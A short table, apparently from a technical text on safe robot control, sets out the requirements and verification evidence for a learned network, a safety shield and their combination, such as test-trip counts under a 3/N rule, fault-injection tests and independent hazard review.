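| Network | The exact version for deployment meets a stated accident limit without the shield, if it may have to run alone | Enough test trips for that limit under the 3/N rule, a review of the worst runs and, where possible, formal verification |
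| Shield | All five conditions of the guarantee hold | A comparison of the model with real transitions, tests with faulty and late readings, proof that a permitted action always exists, the slowest response time and an independent review of the hazard list |
| Combination | The robot completes its task safely, including after interventions | Joint trials that force interventions, a normal intervention rate, and tests of the fallback and of the return to the network |
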